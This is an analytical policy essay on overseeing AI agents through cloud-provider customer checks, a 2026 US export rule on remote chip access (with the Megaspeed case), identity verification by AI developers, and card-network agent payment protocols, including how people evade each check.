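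These are good reasons to expect the checks to prevent little misuse, which would match the banks' experience, but they are weaker arguments against keeping records for investigators. The Bureau of Industry and Security complained that hackers move to new servers before officials can trace them, and that foreign resellers may have no record of who rented the old ones. Verified records would help in at least some of these cases, though not when the customer used a stolen identity.

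Foreign customers could also avoid the checks by renting from a non-American company. Feldgoise and Dohmen, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, advised the government to go ahead with customer identification but postpone the reports on AI training until allies had adopted matching rules. Otherwise, they argued, both honest and malicious developers would have a reason to leave American providers. They also asked the department to explain more clearly which dangers the reports were meant to reduce.

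CSET's advice suits the oversight of agents because identification covers small accounts, which training reports miss. Following it would give up most of the ability to oversee foreign training in the meantime, though providers would still have verified the names of their largest foreign customers and could answer official requests about them. Feldgoise and Dohmen acknowledge that hackers can also use foreign providers, which limits what identification by American firms alone can achieve.

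### Splitting the work, renting through others and owning the chips

Some American bank customers split their cash deposits to stay below the reporting limit, a practice called structuring, which Congress made a crime. An AI developer could similarly evade a threshold by dividing its work among several providers. If ten providers shared a 10^26 run equally, each would see about 3,200 chips.

This kind of evasion has technical limits, because chips that train one model together have to exchange large amounts of data, so developers prefer a single, closely connected cluster. Egan and Heim also want providers to compare records, but American competition law may restrict what rivals can tell each other. They suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. They add that the government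 could collect regional totals every six months. A sudden rise in smaller rentals from one country might then reveal structuring that no single provider had noticed.

A customer can also pretend to be someone else. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* predicts that if a rule targeted foreigners, they would use American stand-ins or invent American identities, and that the rule would only inconvenience state hackers. Egan and Heim had hoped the federal register of beneficial owners would expose shell companies, but it no longer covers domestic companies.

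Reselling puts another company between the provider and the user. The January 2024 proposal addressed this, but it relied on American providers to police foreign resellers that bring them business. The department could not estimate how many such resellers existed, because providers treat the information as confidential. The proposal also excluded foreign subsidiaries of American providers from its definition of a provider.

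A developer that owns its chips does not need a cloud provider. Egan and Heim suggested that the government might extend the scheme to companies' own data centres, with large technology firms monitoring and recording their internal use. The scheme would then cover some of these developers, but the provider and the customer would be the same company, so no independent party would hold the billing records.

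Monitoring customers' conduct may work better than checking their identity when that identity is false. Under the proposed rule, providers that ran an approved programme to detect and deter abuse could earn an exemption from customer identification, but not from training reports. Kelly and Saade's *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* recommends a consortium in which providers would use federated learning to train a shared detection model without pooling their data. The Institute for Security and Technology also preferred this approach. Monitoring suits agents better than a compute threshold does, because an attack from a small server can still produce suspicious traffic. However, traffic from a purchasing agent that overspends would look normal.

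### Foreign dependence on American providers

Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about two-thirds of the world IaaS market in 2024, according to Allison and Triolo. Their share would give an American rule its reach, and it also makes other governments worry about how Washington might use that reach. Under the proposal, the US government could have ordered these companies to cut off one foreign customer or all customers from a country. The Secretary of Commerce would have had to consult other departments, explain the decision in writing and renew it after a year. The affected country would have had no vote on the decision.

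The government would automatically have received the names of foreign resellers and of foreigners training large models, and it could have requested other customer records through legal process. Even this limited access troubled some allies. Allison and Triolo describe a report to President Macron in which French AI experts warned that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". The cloud companies would also have learned more about their customers' plans, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop models that compete with their customers' models.

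Some supporters of cloud checks openly want to use this dependence. Egan and Heim argued that their scheme would give the United States more leverage to promote its AI standards abroad. A rule adopted to catch hackers could become a tool of trade or foreign policy. Customers who expect that have another reason to rent elsewhere, and Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu already compete with the American companies in some markets.

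Allison and Triolo suggest that developers could instead report to their own governments, which would share selected information with one another. The EU already has part of such a system. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission. When Egan and Heim reviewed other countries' positions in 2023, Britain was considering how to use measurements of compute, and Japan saw no need for further AI regulation. If developers report to their own governments, a French company doesn't have to send its plans to Washington, but the system depends on developers' honesty. Allison and Triolo would therefore have cloud companies confirm that each large customer had notified its government, without passing on details of the customer's training run.

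## Licences for renting advanced chips to Chinese companies

American export controls have long required companies to get a government licence before sending certain goods abroad. Since 19 November 2026, the controls have also covered rented compute. The change came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an "interim final" rule, which took effect immediately, with public comment to follow. The rule is already binding, unlike the customer checks for cloud providers that the bureau proposed in 2024.

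The rule uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because of an executive order on terminology. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is an advanced AI chip.

### What the rule requires

A company needs a licence to export an advanced AI chip, re-export it or transfer it within a foreign country if it knows that the chip will go to a data centre that supplies a significant volume of compute to a company from a listed country. The data centre can be anywhere in the world. Officials decide on applications case by case.

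The duty to get a licence continues after the chips are sold. If a data centre in Malaysia takes on a large Chinese customer two years after buying its chips, the owner or operator needs a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale, and it covers American chips built into foreign-made equipment.

A customer falls under the rule if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are on the embargo list, including China, and the rule treats Hong Kong as part of China. The rule therefore covers a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, whatever address is on the contract. A start-up that a Chinese citizen runs from London apparently falls outside the rule unless a company from a listed country owns it.

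Companies break this part of the rule only if they have "knowledge" of the prohibited use. American export regulations define knowledge to include awareness that such use is highly probable, which officials can infer if a company deliberately avoids learning the facts. The rule also requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, looking for any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries.

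The bureau exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users, because it sees them as less of a threat to national security. This exception will be hard to police because the chips that rank videos can also train a language model, and an operator often can't see what its customers are running.

Data centres that were already providing significant compute to companies from the listed countries have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

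A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. The bureau considers these countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion, in which chips end up with unauthorised users. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the required reports are filed.

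### How much compute is "significant"

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is how many trillion operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Chips process shorter numbers faster, so multiplying by bit length gives a similar result at different bit lengths. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and the newer B200 performs about 2,250 trillion.

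H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

B200: 2,250 × 16 = 36,000, and 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips

Nvidia also sells racks of 72 chips from the same generation as the B200. Each rack scores about 2.9 million, so slightly more than four racks reach the threshold.

This threshold is low by the standards of frontier training. At 40% efficiency, 760 H100s would complete about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. They would need more than ten years to complete 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold for a training run in President Biden's 2023 order. But the rule is also meant to restrict running advanced models, and 760 chips can serve many users. At $2 per chip-hour, renting them would cost about $13 million a year.

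Egan and Heim's scheme for cloud providers would have counted the operations each customer used. The November rule counts the capacity a customer can reach, whether or not the chips are in use. An operator can find that figure in a contract without monitoring workloads, which makes the threshold easy to apply.

Capacity at several sites counts together if the sites are "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm expects the threshold and the method of adding up capacity across sites to be key subjects of industry comments.

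### Is renting a chip an export?

A company can rent a chip over a network without the chip leaving its data centre. In 2009 the bureau advised that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity in this way, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent Nvidia chips to a Chinese company that could not have imported them without a licence. The alert concludes that the new rule "materially narrows" the old position without entirely overturning it.

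The rule avoids the problem by regulating the movement of chips according to their eventual use, as older rules do for parts that might end up in a weapons programme. It can cover chips already abroad because American export regulations define a "transfer" to include a change of use or user within a country, even if the item never moves.

Lawyers also disagree about past rentals. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's statements about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable". Even before November, the bureau required a licence to export advanced chips for companies headquartered in China. It could argue that a data centre that bought chips to serve such a company had bought them "for" that company. The data centre could answer that the bureau had twice said that renting out computing capacity was not covered.

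Congress could settle the question for the future by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but it still needs the Senate's approval. The department invoked the 2018 act for the November rule, including to skip the usual advance notice and comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). An operator facing penalties could argue that the 2018 act does not cover rentals, a defence that the bill would largely remove.

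### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, is the best-documented example of the trade that the rule targets. Reuters reviewed internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. They include $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware that the United States restricts for China, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). The headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars.

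Some of the largest transactions involved Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. One entry records a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another records a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. Both come to about $3.45 million per system, so the systems were probably 72-chip racks like those Megaspeed advertises on its website. If so, the 440 systems alone had over 100 times the capacity that now requires a licence. Even with eight chips each, they would have had about ten times that capacity.

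The records don't identify who used the chips, show whether Chinese companies accessed them remotely, or show any hardware going to China. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang, who ran Megaspeed until August 2025. Chips in Shanghai would point to smuggling, which was illegal long before November, but Huang's link to the data centre doesn't establish that Megaspeed supplied them.

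On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The listing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that diversion occurred. Suppliers now need a licence to send these companies anything covered by American export regulations, and officials will review applications with a presumption of denial.

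Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 over possible false declarations about server purchases, according to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips in violation of American restrictions. There were no known charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November 2026, according to *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026).

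The case is good evidence that the rule reaches a large market, but weaker evidence of how companies will evade it, because the contracts predate the rule and may have been legal. The headquarters test would have easily caught the biggest known customer, since Apex's parent is one of China's best-known companies. Finding out who used the compute would have been much harder. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) describes about $300 million of cloud agreements between Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries, so the customer named in a contract was sometimes another part of the same group. According to Cheong and Liang's *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026), Megaspeed had seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets.

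### Ways round the rule

The rule's most obvious weakness is that customers can hide behind shell companies. It depends on finding a customer's ultimate parent, but researchers who posed as customers found that many company-formation firms would sell them an untraceable company. Under the knowledge standard, a data centre operator that made honest enquiries but was deceived by a shell company has probably not broken the rule, and the hidden customer has the compute until investigators find it. An operator that earns $13 million a year from a customer also has little reason to enquire much further than the law requires.

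A customer can also spread its rentals over several sites or providers so that no single site or linked group passes the threshold. As with the thresholds proposed for cloud providers, spreading rentals works poorly for training a large model but much better for running a finished one, since each request can go to a different site. The rule is therefore likely to restrict training more effectively than it restricts large numbers of AI agents.

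The rule also does little to control compute that involves no American technology or foreign operator. Chinese developers can use chips from domestic makers such as Huawei in data centres at home. Smuggled Nvidia chips in China are illegal, but no foreign data centre operator can check who uses them.

### Can the bureau enforce it?

The Megaspeed inquiry illustrates how slowly enforcement can move. A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) says that Commerce began investigating in 2024, after its monitoring found suspicious activity. Commerce asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed Huang. Megaspeed was blacklisted 17 months later. It was still approving contracts in 2025, after the inquiry began.

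Accounts of the delay differ. The two departments say that Justice took the lead in a criminal investigation after the inspection. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the inquiry stalled after the lawyer intervened. If the intervention caused the delay, it would be an example of the bureau's capture by the industry it regulates, but the timing alone doesn't prove that it did.

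The departments also cite as successes six investigations under the Trump administration, in which prosecutors have charged 17 defendants over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. Those cases concern physical goods, which leave customs records and can be seized. For rented compute, investigators need contracts and network records from data centres in other countries, and usually the local government's help.

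Singapore's ministries say they "do not condone" the use of ties to Singapore to get round other countries' export controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). Under the rule, governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and tighter chip controls. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, not the bureau that has to carry it out, according to the bureau's own *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

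### Objections and replies

Industry lawyers object most to the uncertainty. Companies had to comply before they could comment, and they don't know whether the government will treat their past rentals as violations. Supporters can reply that advance notice would have given Chinese companies time to sign long contracts, and that existing services have a 90-day transition. That justifies the speed of the rule but doesn't address the problem of an operator that relied on the bureau's earlier opinions.

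The cost of checking customers is a weaker objection. The most that banks reported spending on one customer review was $4,500, about 0.03% of what a customer at the threshold pays in a year. The larger costs are the lost business and the work of separating Chinese customers' compute from everyone else's. Operators may also turn away small Chinese-owned firms that need no licence, as banks turn away customers to avoid risk.

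Chip makers also argue that controls help their Chinese competitors. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called American export controls a failure that had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. The bureau answers that the new rule is a "logical extension" of controls on physical shipments, which achieve little if the same companies can rent the same chips in a nearby country. AsiaOne also reports that Apex paid Megaspeed and other firms about $4.2 billion in advance, which suggests that Chinese companies still badly wanted Nvidia's chips. This supports the bureau's view that the gap in the controls was important, but it also indicates how much money the rule could send to Chinese chip makers.

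### What the rule does for AI safety

The bureau says the rule is meant to protect national security by preventing the listed countries' companies from using American chips for AI that could help develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage, steal algorithms or spread disinformation. If the rule slows such work, it reduces some serious risks. The rule applies to customers according to their owners' nationality, and apart from the recommender exception, its licence test does not depend on how customers use the compute.

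The rule is therefore poorly suited to AI safety. A data centre needs a licence to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese company analysing medical scans, but not to rent 100,000 to a British company training a model with dangerous abilities. An agent on a single eight-chip server uses about 1% of the threshold, so the rule would not identify who is responsible for it even if its principal were Chinese.

The licensing system could still become useful for safety because it lets officials influence individual data centres and attach conditions to licences. Under a January 2026 chip rule in the Federal Register, officials already ask licence applicants to list remote users from China, Russia and several other places, and to show that the recipient of the chips will screen its customers. Officials could also require operators to report large training runs or keep the ability to stop them. But such conditions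 would bind only operators that need a licence, and most of the largest AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are American.

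## Identity checks on the users of AI models

The AI company that hosts the model behind the joinery's agent learns much more about the agent than a cloud provider could, because it receives every instruction and produces every answer. It can also close the account at any time, but it may know little about the person who opened it. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore begun buying identity checks from Persona, the kind of vendor that banks and online platforms use to check customers remotely.

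### How a check works

The user submits a photo of an identity document and a live selfie, as when opening a bank account remotely. Mobile ID World's *Anthropic Adds Mobile ID Verification for Claude via Persona* explains that Persona checks the document for Anthropic, tests whether a live person is at the camera, and confirms that the person matches the document. OpenAI's test has included turning the head and blinking, according to *AI巨头收紧身份验证* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Anthropic accepts only physical documents, not scans, screenshots or digital driving licences, according to its help page *Identity verification on Claude*.

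Organisations have to supply more than individuals. Anthropic asks for a legal name, address and registration number, plus photo identification from the person applying. According to its *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI may ask for official business documents and the intended use, and may compare the answers with registration or tax records.

Persona, not Anthropic, stores the images of the user's document and face. Anthropic can open them through Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal, and decides how long Persona keeps them. Huxiu reports that OpenAI receives only the result when ChatGPT users prove their age. Because the images are stored outside the developer's systems, a thief who broke into those systems would not find a store of passports. This gives less protection against governments, because Anthropic will hand over verification data if valid legal process requires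 it.

In June 2026 Anthropic also told users that Persona would delete their data in line with set retention limits. By 30 August Anthropic had removed that sentence from the page, though Persona may still delete the data. Neither version of the page gave a number of days.

### Who has to pass a check

OpenAI started with software developers, introducing a check in April 2025 for organisations that use its programming interface (API), through which other companies' software sends requests to its models. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reports that passing the check unlocked advanced models and extra capabilities. By October 2026 OpenAI was saying it might require an identity check, a business check or both for certain products, features, models or programs. Advertisers need only the business check. Organisations that fail keep their existing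 access.

Checks on consumers followed. In January 2026, Huxiu reports, OpenAI began using a model that estimates a user's age from signals such as how old the account is and when it is active. Users who appear to be under 18 get a restricted version of ChatGPT, and adults the model misjudges can lift the restrictions by proving their age. OpenAI also occasionally asks users for government identification to confirm that they are eligible for its services, and it makes no exceptions, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*

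Anthropic's identity checks began in April 2026, although they are often dated to its privacy policy of July 2026. A spokesperson quoted in Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) said the checks applied to "a small number of cases" of apparent fraud or abuse. In June, another spokesperson described them as a way for users with flagged accounts to appeal instead of losing access, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026).

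Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reported that Anthropic's July policy covered personal accounts but not business or API customers. That exemption may no longer hold, because Anthropic had added business verification to its help page by the end of August. Anthropic's *K12 terms*, its contract for schools, also require the customer to help Anthropic verify the customer's identity and use of the service.

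A developer can also use identity checks to give selected people abilities that it withholds from everyone else. Security researchers are obvious candidates, because testing a system for weaknesses looks much like attacking it. OpenAI says that some models and programs require separate review and approval as well as verification. For security researchers, the review matters more than the identity check, because a passport doesn't show whether its holder has permission to test a bank's network.

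### Exaggerated press reports

Some reports make the checks sound universal, as does the headline of it-daily's *Claude Users Face Mandatory ID Verification* (2026), but that article says only that Anthropic reserves the right to check personal accounts. Huxiu predicts that complex agent tasks will probably trigger a check at Anthropic, but Anthropic's own list of triggers doesn't mention agents. The listed triggers are access to certain capabilities, "routine platform integrity checks" and other safety or compliance measures.

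In November 2026, Russian media reported that Anthropic was about to bar employees of Russian companies from using Claude, even if they work abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) notes that the rule dates from 2025 and that the lists of supported countries from May and November 2026 are identical.

Anthropic's spokespeople have described the checks more narrowly than the company's written terms do. As the Miami Herald notes, a "routine" check could reach users whose accounts nobody has flagged. Anthropic had published no total for checks or closures by 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026), so outsiders can't tell which description is closer to its practice.

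### The developers' reasons

Anthropic says the checks are meant to prevent abuse, enforce its usage policies and meet legal obligations. An example of a legal obligation came in June 2026, when the US government barred foreign users from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most advanced models. Techzine reports that Anthropic could not immediately tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic says the July policy had nothing to do with its newest models, which is plausible because the checks had started two months before the order.

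Anthropic's usage policies exclude people in countries such as Russia and China, companies registered there and those companies' employees abroad. They also exclude companies elsewhere that are more than 50% owned from such countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* defends the ownership rule with an argument that is partly about security and partly commercial: firms controlled from these countries could use its models to advance their own AI through distillation (training one model on another's answers) and then compete with American and allied companies.

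### What the check reveals about an agent

Hosted models are unusually useful for oversight because the developer can link a verified person to a log of what an agent asked the model to do, and can cut the agent off. Investigators can obtain some of this information. Anthropic, for example, processes lawful government requests for the content of users' conversations and other records.

However, the check is poorly suited to overseeing agents, because it identifies an account holder, and one account can run thousands of agents. The joinery's owner installed her agent from an app store, so the account with the AI company probably belongs to the app's publisher. Persona would check someone at the publisher, and the AI company would have no verified information about the joinery. If the agent ordered ten times too much timber, investigators would have to ask the publisher which customer the agent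 was working for. A dishonest publisher could refuse to answer, or might never have asked its customers who they were.

The check is also an odd way to enforce Anthropic's regional rules, which depend on where users are, who employs them and who owns their company. A passport establishes citizenship, which the rules don't mention. A residence permit, which OpenAI accepts, would be better evidence of where someone lives. The details Anthropic lists for companies don't include the beneficial owner, so a Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary could answer every question truthfully without revealing its parent.

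### Resold and borrowed accounts

People whom a developer would refuse can buy access from someone it has accepted. The reseller passes the identity check once, then forwards other people's requests through the account. People can also steal access, because software identifies itself to an API with a key, a string of characters that works for whoever holds it. In both cases, the developer's records identify the account holder instead of the person using the model.

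In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave the best official evidence of the illegal resale of API access. It had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026) attributes the attackers' low costs largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software was originally meant for authorised security testing. The NCSC didn't say how many attackers used resellers or how the resellers got their access.

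Developers have tried to make resale harder. OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation and warns that further attempts may lead to blocked access, so a reseller who wants 50 verified accounts needs 50 people. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic may also check a user's identity if it sees signs of unauthorised resale.

Users can get around identity checks by hiring other people to pass them. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026) describes a shadow business in Russia that verifies Claude accounts with the documents of citizens of other former Soviet countries. The evidence is weak, since Life.ru receives state funding and relies here on a Telegram channel. The method is still plausible, because stand-ins with genuine documents can also pass banks' checks.

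### Models that need no account

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own computer or a rented server. They don't need an account with the developer, who can't see how they use the model or withdraw it from them. Another company may host the model and check its customers' identities, but users can avoid those checks by switching to a host without them or running the model themselves.

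Developers could ask for identification before letting someone download a model, but that would achieve little, because anyone who passed the check could share copies. The remaining obstacle is that a large model needs expensive chips. Users without them have to rent, and a cloud provider might then check their identity.

Identity checks on hosted models restrict only what open-weight models can't do equally well. Huxiu says readers who object to the checks can use a local model if they accept weaker performance. For some purposes the weaker model is good enough. According to the NCSC, the attacks it had seen exploited no new kinds of weakness, and basic security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Checks are more useful for controlling abilities that only the newest hosted models have, but only until other models gain them.

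### Suspended Russian passport holders

In October 2026, Claude users began reporting that Anthropic had closed their accounts right after they uploaded a Russian passport. One was a subscriber living in New Zealand, a supported country, on a four-year visa. Anthropic had charged him two days earlier. Users in Georgia and Armenia described the same experience, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). One of them published a letter in which Anthropic's security team cited "a large number of signals" of policy violations without naming any. Anthropic had not commented when Meduza published its report on 29 October.

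The reports don't establish that Anthropic bans people for their nationality. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence of this, and Anthropic's rules don't mention citizenship. Some holders of Chinese passports kept their accounts, although EconoTimes describes one whom Anthropic approved on 31 October and shut out after a second review on 12 November. Anthropic might instead have banned a user for opening the account while in Russia, which its *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists as a reason for a ban, or for working remotely for a Russian employer.

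The suspensions also came during a wider effort to remove users inside Russia. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) dates the first complaints to 1 October and mentions a customer who had paid $200 a month for more than a year. By the end of November, up to 90% of active Russian accounts may have faced restrictions, from a demand for identification to a complete block, according to one Russian technology employee's estimate in Life.ru's *Claude закрывает двери* (2026).

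Whatever the cause, the outcome is perverse if both sets of reports are right. The subscriber in New Zealand lost his account after showing his own passport, while someone in Moscow could keep theirs by paying for another person's passport. Anthropic could settle part of the question by telling suspended users which rule they broke. Detailed explanations would help resellers avoid detection, but naming the rule would reveal much less than naming the signals used to detect violations.

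### Shared vendors and appeals

OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona for identity checks, so a single breach at Persona could expose customers of both. Users can replace a stolen password but not their face, and Illinois gives facial data special legal protection. SC Media reports that users have criticised Persona's retention of data and its ties to Peter Thiel, who has invested in both Persona and Anthropic. A government that wanted to know who uses AI could also get more information from one vendor than from many separate developers. These risks come from relying on one vendor, and they are not evidence of misuse.

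Mistakes are a more ordinary problem. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer says that his Taiwanese identity card failed the check because his name was in Chinese on the card and in English on his account. He corrected the account to match his passport, but he couldn't try again, and support sent what looked like automated replies. OpenAI says that nobody can manually override a result and that it can't give further details of a decision. Some applicants can retry or appeal, depending on the check.

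Anthropic allows several attempts at the check and offers an appeal, and banned users can still export their data. At least one of the suspended Russian passport holders appealed without success. Both companies judge appeals against their own decisions. A ban at Anthropic is worse for the user than a failed check at OpenAI, which leaves existing access in place. Someone who has built a business on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could suddenly lose access to it without learning why.

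## Card networks as a check on what agents may buy

The AI company behind the joinery's agent may know only who publishes the app, but the bank that issued the joinery's payment card has already identified the joinery. Visa and Mastercard, the networks that connect such banks to merchants, are now registering AI agents and giving them ways to pay.

### How a card payment works

When the joinery's owner pays a sawmill $800 by card, the sawmill sends the card details and the amount to its own bank. That bank passes them through the card network to the issuing bank, which gave the joinery its card. The issuing bank checks that the card is valid, that the joinery has enough money or credit, and that the payment doesn't look fraudulent. It approves or declines the payment within seconds. The banks move the money later. The sawmill pays a fee, and the issuing bank and the network each take a share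 of it.

Several features of card payments are useful for overseeing agents. The issuing bank has checked the cardholder's identity, and the merchant's bank has checked the merchant. The issuing bank can cap spending or block whole categories of merchant. Both banks and the network keep a record of each payment. If the cardholder disputes a payment, the issuing bank can issue a chargeback, which takes the money back from the merchant's bank under the network's rules.

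Payment tokens are also common already. Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said in the company's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that tokens were nearing 60% of the network's online transactions worldwide. Card networks can therefore give agents tokens by adding conditions to a technology they already use, which should limit the networks' added costs. Banks are less confident about their own costs. Mastercard's *Encoding trust* quotes figures showing that 85% of financial institutions think their current systems and expansion plans are insufficient for agents.

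Card systems are also designed for payments that a person is present for or has specifically agreed to in advance. An owner who tells an agent to keep a workshop stocked has agreed to a goal, and the agent chooses the payments.

### An agent's purchase, step by step

Visa developed its Trusted Agent Protocol with Cloudflare and launched it in October 2025. The protocol mainly helps merchants recognise agents. Mastercard's Agent Pay is a payment service built around tokens. If the joinery's agent bought plywood through either network, the purchase would run roughly as follows.

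1. *Register the agent.* The app's publisher applies to the network. Visa keeps a registry of approved agents and their public keys, which anyone can use to check an agent's signature. Mastercard also makes agents register, and only verified ones can start a payment, according to PPC Land's *Mastercard bets future payments run through AI agents instead of people*.
2. *Authorise it.* The owner links the joinery's card and sets conditions, such as $1,000 a month.
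3. *Issue a token.* The agent gets a token instead of the card number. Mastercard says its tokens hold the agent to the permissions and limits that the user has set, even for recurring payments.
4. *Sign the request.* The agent adds a digital signature to its requests to the sawmill's website. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) explains that each signature carries a time stamp, works only once and is tied to one website and one operation, either browsing or paying. A thief who copied it could not use it at another shop.
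5. *Verify the agent.* The sawmill, or the company that delivers its web pages, checks the signature against the registry. The sawmill then sends the payment to its bank in the usual way.
6. *Approve the payment and handle disputes.* The issuing bank approves or declines. Mastercard ties the payment to a specific interaction, so the owner can see which agent acted. The payments company Eco reports that Mastercard applies its ordinary rules for tokens: the issuing bank bears losses from fraud if the token was valid, and consumers can still request chargebacks.

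Visa tried to limit the work for merchants. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* quotes a Visa executive calling the system "no-code functionality", though merchants may have to connect to Visa's developer platform to check signatures.

The protocol uses "intent" to mean only the agent's intent. According to Visa (2025), the signature indicates that a trusted agent intends to look up or buy a specific product. It doesn't record what the agent's owner asked for, so the sawmill can confirm that an approved agent intends to buy plywood, but not that the joinery that owns the agent asked for it.

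### Signed records of what the user wanted

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is designed to fill this gap with "mandates". Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards, describes these as signed digital credentials that capture what a user has authorised an agent to do. The joinery's owner might sign a mandate for 20 sheets of 12 mm plywood at no more than $900. A merchant or payment company could check the order against the mandate before taking any money, and nobody could alter the mandate later without invalidating the signature.

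Mastercard and Google introduced a related record, Verifiable Intent, in March 2026. Mastercard planned to build it into Agent Pay within months, so a single purchase may use both card tokens and signed mandates. Mastercard's technical description, *Verifiable Intent*, is a version 0.1 draft that defines a chain of linked credentials meant to prove that an agent stayed within what its user authorized. *Verifiable Intent* says that without such a record, nobody involved in a purchase can verify that the agent did what the user wanted.

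How well a mandate protects the owner depends on its wording. Someone has to turn a request like "get some more plywood" into a thickness, a quantity and a price, and that will often be the agent. If the agent misreads the request and the owner approves the mandate without looking closely, she has authorized the wrong purchase.

### Many partners, few purchases

Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production in October 2026 and expected the number to double in the coming months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). But *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that McInerney expected agents' purchases to remain "very small" next to the rest of Visa's business over the next four quarters. Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its financial year and didn't disclose how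 many came from agents.

Mastercard has a similar gap between the payments banks can support and those customers make. Its *Europe is Building the Foundations for Trusted Agentic Commerce* says that every bank issuing Mastercard cards in Europe is enabled for Agent Pay at the network level, but The Paypers' *Mastercard one in ten shoppers to use AI by 2030* mentions only "several" live payments by agents in Europe this year. Mastercard has also opened a test environment in Britain where retailers can try agents' purchases, including dispute handling, before offering them to customers.

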